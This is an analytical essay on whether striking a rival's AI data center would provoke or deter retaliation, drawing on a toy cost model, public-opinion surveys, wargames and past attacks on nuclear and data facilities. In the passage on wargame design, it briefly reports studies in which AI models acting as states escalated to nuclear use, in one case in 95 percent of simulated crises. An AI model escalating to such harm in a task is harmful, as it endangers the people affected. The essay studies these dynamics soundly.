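| Situation | D | Added chance | Total cost | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precedent | 25 | 0.4 | 45 | Holds back |
| A's strike sets a precedent | 10 | 0.4 | 30 | Retaliates |
| A's threat to hit back becomes more believable | 10 | 0.9 | 55 | Holds back |
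| B expects a 0.7 chance of another strike even if it holds back | 10 | 0.2 | 20 | Retaliates |

In the last two rows, the chance of another strike is 0.9 if B retaliates. In the last row, though, it is already 0.7 if B does nothing, so retaliating adds only 0.2. A's threat is equally believable in both rows, but in the last it doesn't deter B, because B is likely to be struck again even if it does nothing.

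So A has to convince B both that it will strike again if B retaliates and that it will stop if B holds back. The promise to stop is hard to believe from a government that attacked because it feared B's research. B could make it more believable by accepting inspectors. If inspections reduced the chance of another unprovoked strike from 0.7 to 0.1, retaliation would add 0.8 to the chance of another strike, and B would hold back (40 against 50).

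A's strike can also raise or lower R. If A has destroyed the only data center B cared about, R might fall to 20. B would then retaliate even if A's strike had set no precedent and D was still 25 (40 against 33). Iraq was in roughly this position when it began bombing Bushehr, having already lost Osirak. If the strike has instead made B's few remaining data centers more valuable to it, R might rise to 80, and B would hold back even with D at 10 (40 against 42).

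Some measures meant to keep a conflict small could make retaliation more likely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of countries demonstrating that their retaliatory strikes would hit only data centers, not cities. This might well prevent a larger war, but it would also make retaliation safer for B. If the added chance of another strike fell from 0.4 to 0.2, B would retaliate with D still at 25 (40 against 35).

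A could avoid this problem by making its AI industry better at absorbing losses, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend. If that cut B's gain to 25, B would hold back even with the precedent (25 against 30).

Among other things, the model leaves out that B could hit something other than a data center and that its leaders might act in anger without weighing the consequences. They also have to guess how likely A is to strike again. Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for deterrence than what is true, so A could fully intend to stop and still fail to deter B.

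### Surveys on revenge

Researchers can't observe G or D directly, but they can ask people when they would support hitting back. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described one such experiment in Good Authority, a political science site, before publishing their full study in 2019.

In a survey experiment, almost 1,100 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, each read about an attack on critical US infrastructure. Some read about a cyberattack, others about an airstrike or a nuclear attack, and the damage also varied. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 percent supported retaliatory airstrikes after a cyberattack, 55 percent after an airstrike and 62 percent after a nuclear attack.

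The cyberattack and the conventional attack killed comparable numbers of people, so the 13-point gap between them came from the method. If this carries over to data centers, A would provoke less demand for revenge by wrecking B's training run with malicious code than by bombing the building. But only 55 percent supported airstrikes after a conventional attack that killed thousands, and a missile hitting a data center at night might kill very few people.

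Later surveys disagree on what makes people want to retaliate. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed television news reports about cyber and conventional terrorist attacks to 2,028 people in three countries, and found support for retaliating against cyberattacks that killed people. In *Responding to uncertainty* (2023), Hedgecock and Sukin instead found strong support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack.

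Hedgecock and Sukin varied the weapon, the damage, how certain the government was about who was responsible, and when it found out. They concluded that the most important factor was how covert the attack was. This may explain part of Kreps and Schneider's result, because people tend to assume that hackers are harder to identify than bombers. An acknowledged missile strike would remove any doubt about who was responsible.

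Leal and Musgrave's experiment on cyberattacks bears more directly on whether B would copy A's strike. According to Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*, respondents cared less about the attacker's stated reason or the type of target than about the fact that an attack had happened. Respondents preferred to answer a cyberattack with another, and supported going further only under some conditions. So A probably couldn't calm B's public by explaining that B's model was dangerous, and B's public might see a strike on A's data center as a natural response.

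People reacted more mildly to a real attack. After the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders got into American government networks through widely used software, The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reported a general reluctance to escalate. But only 48 percent of Americans had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about the hack. B's public would be much more likely to notice a burning data center that had taken its email and banking apps offline.

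Public opinion can push a government toward war or hold it back, but these surveys mostly asked Americans. If the United States struck first, B's public would be Chinese, and its government doesn't have to win elections. The surveys are therefore more useful for predicting how Americans would respond to a Chinese strike.

These experiments also mostly concern a first attack, so they provide little evidence about precedent. In a better test, researchers would tell half the respondents that their own country had already destroyed the attacker's data center, and see whether this made them less angry or more willing to accept a settlement. Sukin and Seitz have designed a survey that could be adapted for this. They vary whether an attack on the United States hits a conventional military base, a nuclear facility or a civilian one, and ask respondents to choose between concessions and retaliation.

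### Wargames about AI rivalry

Wargames put players in a developing crisis where they must live with their earlier decisions. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to advanced AI, usually four teams play either governments, such as the United States and China, or large technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

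That is a danger for A if its strike puts it ahead, because B would then be the government that thinks it is falling behind, and B would also have a grievance.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion program to build human-level AI within a year. Then an American company announced that it had passed that threshold and asked for government support.

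Participants who believed that the first country to develop advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it made the relationship with China less stable. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The exercise didn't include a strike on a data center, so it is better evidence about why A might attack than about how B would respond. But B's leaders would have to make the same judgment about AI after an attack, and they might be just as divided.

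A companion report, also titled *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), covers four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Participants again played the president's senior advisers, and their response depended on whom they held responsible, which fits Hedgecock and Sukin's survey. A covert attack may delay retaliation because the victim's officials can't agree on whom to blame.

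In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer studied how cyber weapons affect nuclear crises, using a much larger group of 580 players. They found that fear of being hacked gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, and that overconfidence in their own cyberattacks was the greater danger. A government that expected a strike on a data center to work perfectly might make a similar mistake.

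Players in other games have shown considerable restraint. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes wargames about cyberattacks, followed by a survey of 800 people. Players in the role of China's leaders preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. In the survey, about 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose mild diplomatic or economic pressure, and 18 percent wanted a stronger response. Jensen and Valeriano's *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (2019) concludes from simulations and surveys like these that cyber operations give leaders a way to respond to a crisis without going to war.

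The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns against relying on this in a confrontation between the United States and China, because no two nuclear-armed peers have used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Healey and Jervis suggest that both views could be right. Hacking releases pressure in quiet times because it gives leaders a way to act without killing anyone, but it may start a war in a tense period. The timing of A's sabotage could therefore matter as much as the damage it does.

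### What made-up crises can show

Experiments are good at isolating one cause. Because Kreps and Schneider assigned their scenarios at random, the differences in answers probably came from the type of attack rather than from who was answering. Wargames are better at revealing reasons. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, consider the discussion after the game essential because players then explain why they acted as they did.

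Neither method can show how often B would retaliate in reality. Someone filling in an online survey has only a few minutes, sees no intelligence reports and doesn't risk losing a city. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) adds that researchers can't easily recreate a great-power crisis with American participants, and had no such crisis from the previous two decades to compare their results with. Officials are sometimes easier to recruit than they used to be. In July 2026, members of two House committees worked through AI-run cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan in CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise, though members of Congress don't make the final decision to launch missiles.

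The design of a game can also determine its result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. The models avoided war, even when one side received new nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had earlier found that AI models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of his simulated crises.

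Panda and Reddie argue that such games provide evidence about AI models and not about human leaders. League and Dawson mostly agree, and they ran each of their three versions only a few times. But their result is a reason to be cautious about human games too, because B's players will probably retaliate more if the organizers tell them to win the AI race than if they are told to keep their country safe. League and Dawson also note that games encourage players to act when real governments would often do nothing.

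These biases affect the overall level of aggression more than they affect comparisons within one game or survey. The finding that people retaliate less against hackers than against bombers is therefore more useful than the finding that 55 percent would support airstrikes.

### Whether precedent matters at all

Realists, who explain international politics by power and interest, would object that D is close to zero for a great power. In their view, B will destroy A's data center if that makes B safer and A can't stop it, and whether A struck first affects only how B justifies the strike in public.

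*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives this view a mathematical form. Its basic model treats the rivalry between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by sabotaging the other's AI, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage, although both would do better, and economic growth would be highest, if they cooperated. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or AI that escapes control.

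In the basic game, A's first strike gives B no new license to sabotage A, because sabotage was already B's best choice whatever A did. But that follows from the payoffs, which Root had to choose. If sabotage also made B lose its allies, it wouldn't always be B's best choice.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a country disarm a nuclear rival in a first strike or block all of its weapons. If he is right, B has less to fear from A's next model, and so less to gain by bombing the data center that trains it. B would still have to fear A's nuclear weapons, whatever precedent A had set. But Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it *believed* its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless.

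Past attacks give the realist view some support. Iran hit Amazon's data centers before anyone is known to have bombed an Iranian one. International condemnation didn't deter governments from attacking a rival's nuclear program when they feared it.

But the political damage from a strike also depends on the power and interests of other countries and of rival politicians at home. Ukraine depends on American support, so it has reason to care whether Washington sees a strike on Yandex as a fair reply. If China destroyed an American data center, European governments would have to decide whether to join sanctions that would hurt their own exporters, and they could refuse much more easily if the United States had struck first. Neutral countries that host data centers would have to decide whether to move their business away from the attacker.

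Precedent can also change the argument inside B's government. An official who opposes striking A's data centers can normally say that no country does this in peacetime and that nobody knows what would follow. After A's strike, colleagues who want revenge can reply that A has just done it, and that the aftermath gives some indication of what would follow.

Iraq's denials about Bushehr and Obama's reported worry about admitting to Stuxnet suggest that some governments have taken precedent seriously. *If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, a Houston Law Review commentary on self-defense, argues that the formal rules have changed and have shaped world politics. Even if governments use such rules only as excuses, as a realist could say, an excuse still has an effect if it persuades an ally not to impose sanctions.

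In the model, if precedent cuts D from 25 to 10 and the risk of another strike counts 20 against retaliating, precedent changes B's decision only when G is between 30 and 45. B holds back below that range and retaliates above it, with or without the precedent. If B expects A's next AI model to end its independence, G is far above the range, so the realist is right about the most frightening case. Precedent matters more when B is unsure whether retaliation is worth it, and it may affect B's choice of target even when B would retaliate regardless.

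### The cases side by side

| First strike | Peace or war | Open or covert | What was hit in reply | Reason given for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Peace between the two | Open | Missiles toward Dimona, almost ten years later | Revenge, by an Israeli officer's account |
| Israel on Syria's suspected reactor, 2007 | Peace | Unacknowledged | Nothing known | None, and Syria denied any damage |
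| Stuxnet on Iran's centrifuges, 2009–2010 | Peace | Covert | Probably US banks and Saudi Aramco | None, since Iran didn't claim the attacks |
| Israel and the US on Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | Began a war | Open | Israeli cities and a US base in Qatar | The attack on Iran |
| Israel and the US on Iran, February 2026 | Began a war | Open | Amazon in the Gulf, among many other targets | Amazon's support for the US military |
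| Russia on Ukraine's data centers, September 2026 | War | Open | Yandex and Sberbank | Russia's strikes on data centers |
| Ukraine on Yandex, October 2026 | War | Open | More Ukrainian data centers | Military work at the sites |

Only Russia and Ukraine quickly hit the same kind of target in return, and they were already at war. Iraq waited almost a decade to fire at Dimona. In the other cases, the victim hit a different target within its reach or did not retaliate.

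Secrecy seems to have helped Israel avoid retaliation from Syria, and Iran's probable response to Stuxnet was also deniable. War on the Rocks notes that cyberattacks usually destroy less than bombs, so they seem easier both to carry out and to tolerate. In the model, secrecy keeps G low because B's public doesn't demand revenge for an attack it hasn't heard about, but a hidden attack also can't prove A's resolve.

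The table can't show whether strikes deter retaliation, because victims that held back may have had other reasons, and most were much weaker than at least one of their attackers. None of the cases is an open peacetime attack by one great power on another, where deterrence and escalation would both matter most.

### How much another strike could add

Iran, Russia and Ukraine have all attacked data centers, and governments have mostly treated these attacks as part of the wars they were fighting. Such strikes are therefore less novel than they were, and a general who proposes one in the next war won't have to explain the idea.

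Suppose these strikes have already cut the political penalty for hitting a data center *in wartime* to 12, and one more would cut it to 10. If B still weighs the risk of another strike at 20, the extra precedent changes B's decision only if G, its gain from striking, is between 30 and 32. Another drone attack on a cloud company in an existing war would therefore add little to the precedent, unless it was far more destructive than the earlier ones.

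Striking in peacetime could add much more, because the wars of 2026 set little precedent for starting a conflict over a data center. If D for such an attack is still near 25, A's strike could cut it to 10. The effect would be larger if A were the United States, because many governments rely on its protection and would hesitate to condemn it.

Other governments could also raise D. If they imposed severe sanctions on A for its strike and cut off its chip supplies, B would expect the same treatment for copying it. D might rise to 35, and B would hold back (40 against 55). A strike can therefore weaken the taboo or strengthen it, depending on what happens to the attacker. The Security Council condemned Israel for bombing a reactor in 1981, and Israel bombed another in 2007, so condemnation alone probably wouldn't deter further strikes.

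B would also learn from A's strike that A is willing to attack *B* in peacetime, which it couldn't learn from the wars in the Gulf and Ukraine. If that raised B's estimate of the probability of another unprovoked attack from almost zero to 0.7, it could matter more than any change in what other countries consider acceptable. B would have little reason to believe the kind of no-attack promise Mazarr proposes from a government that had just destroyed its data center.
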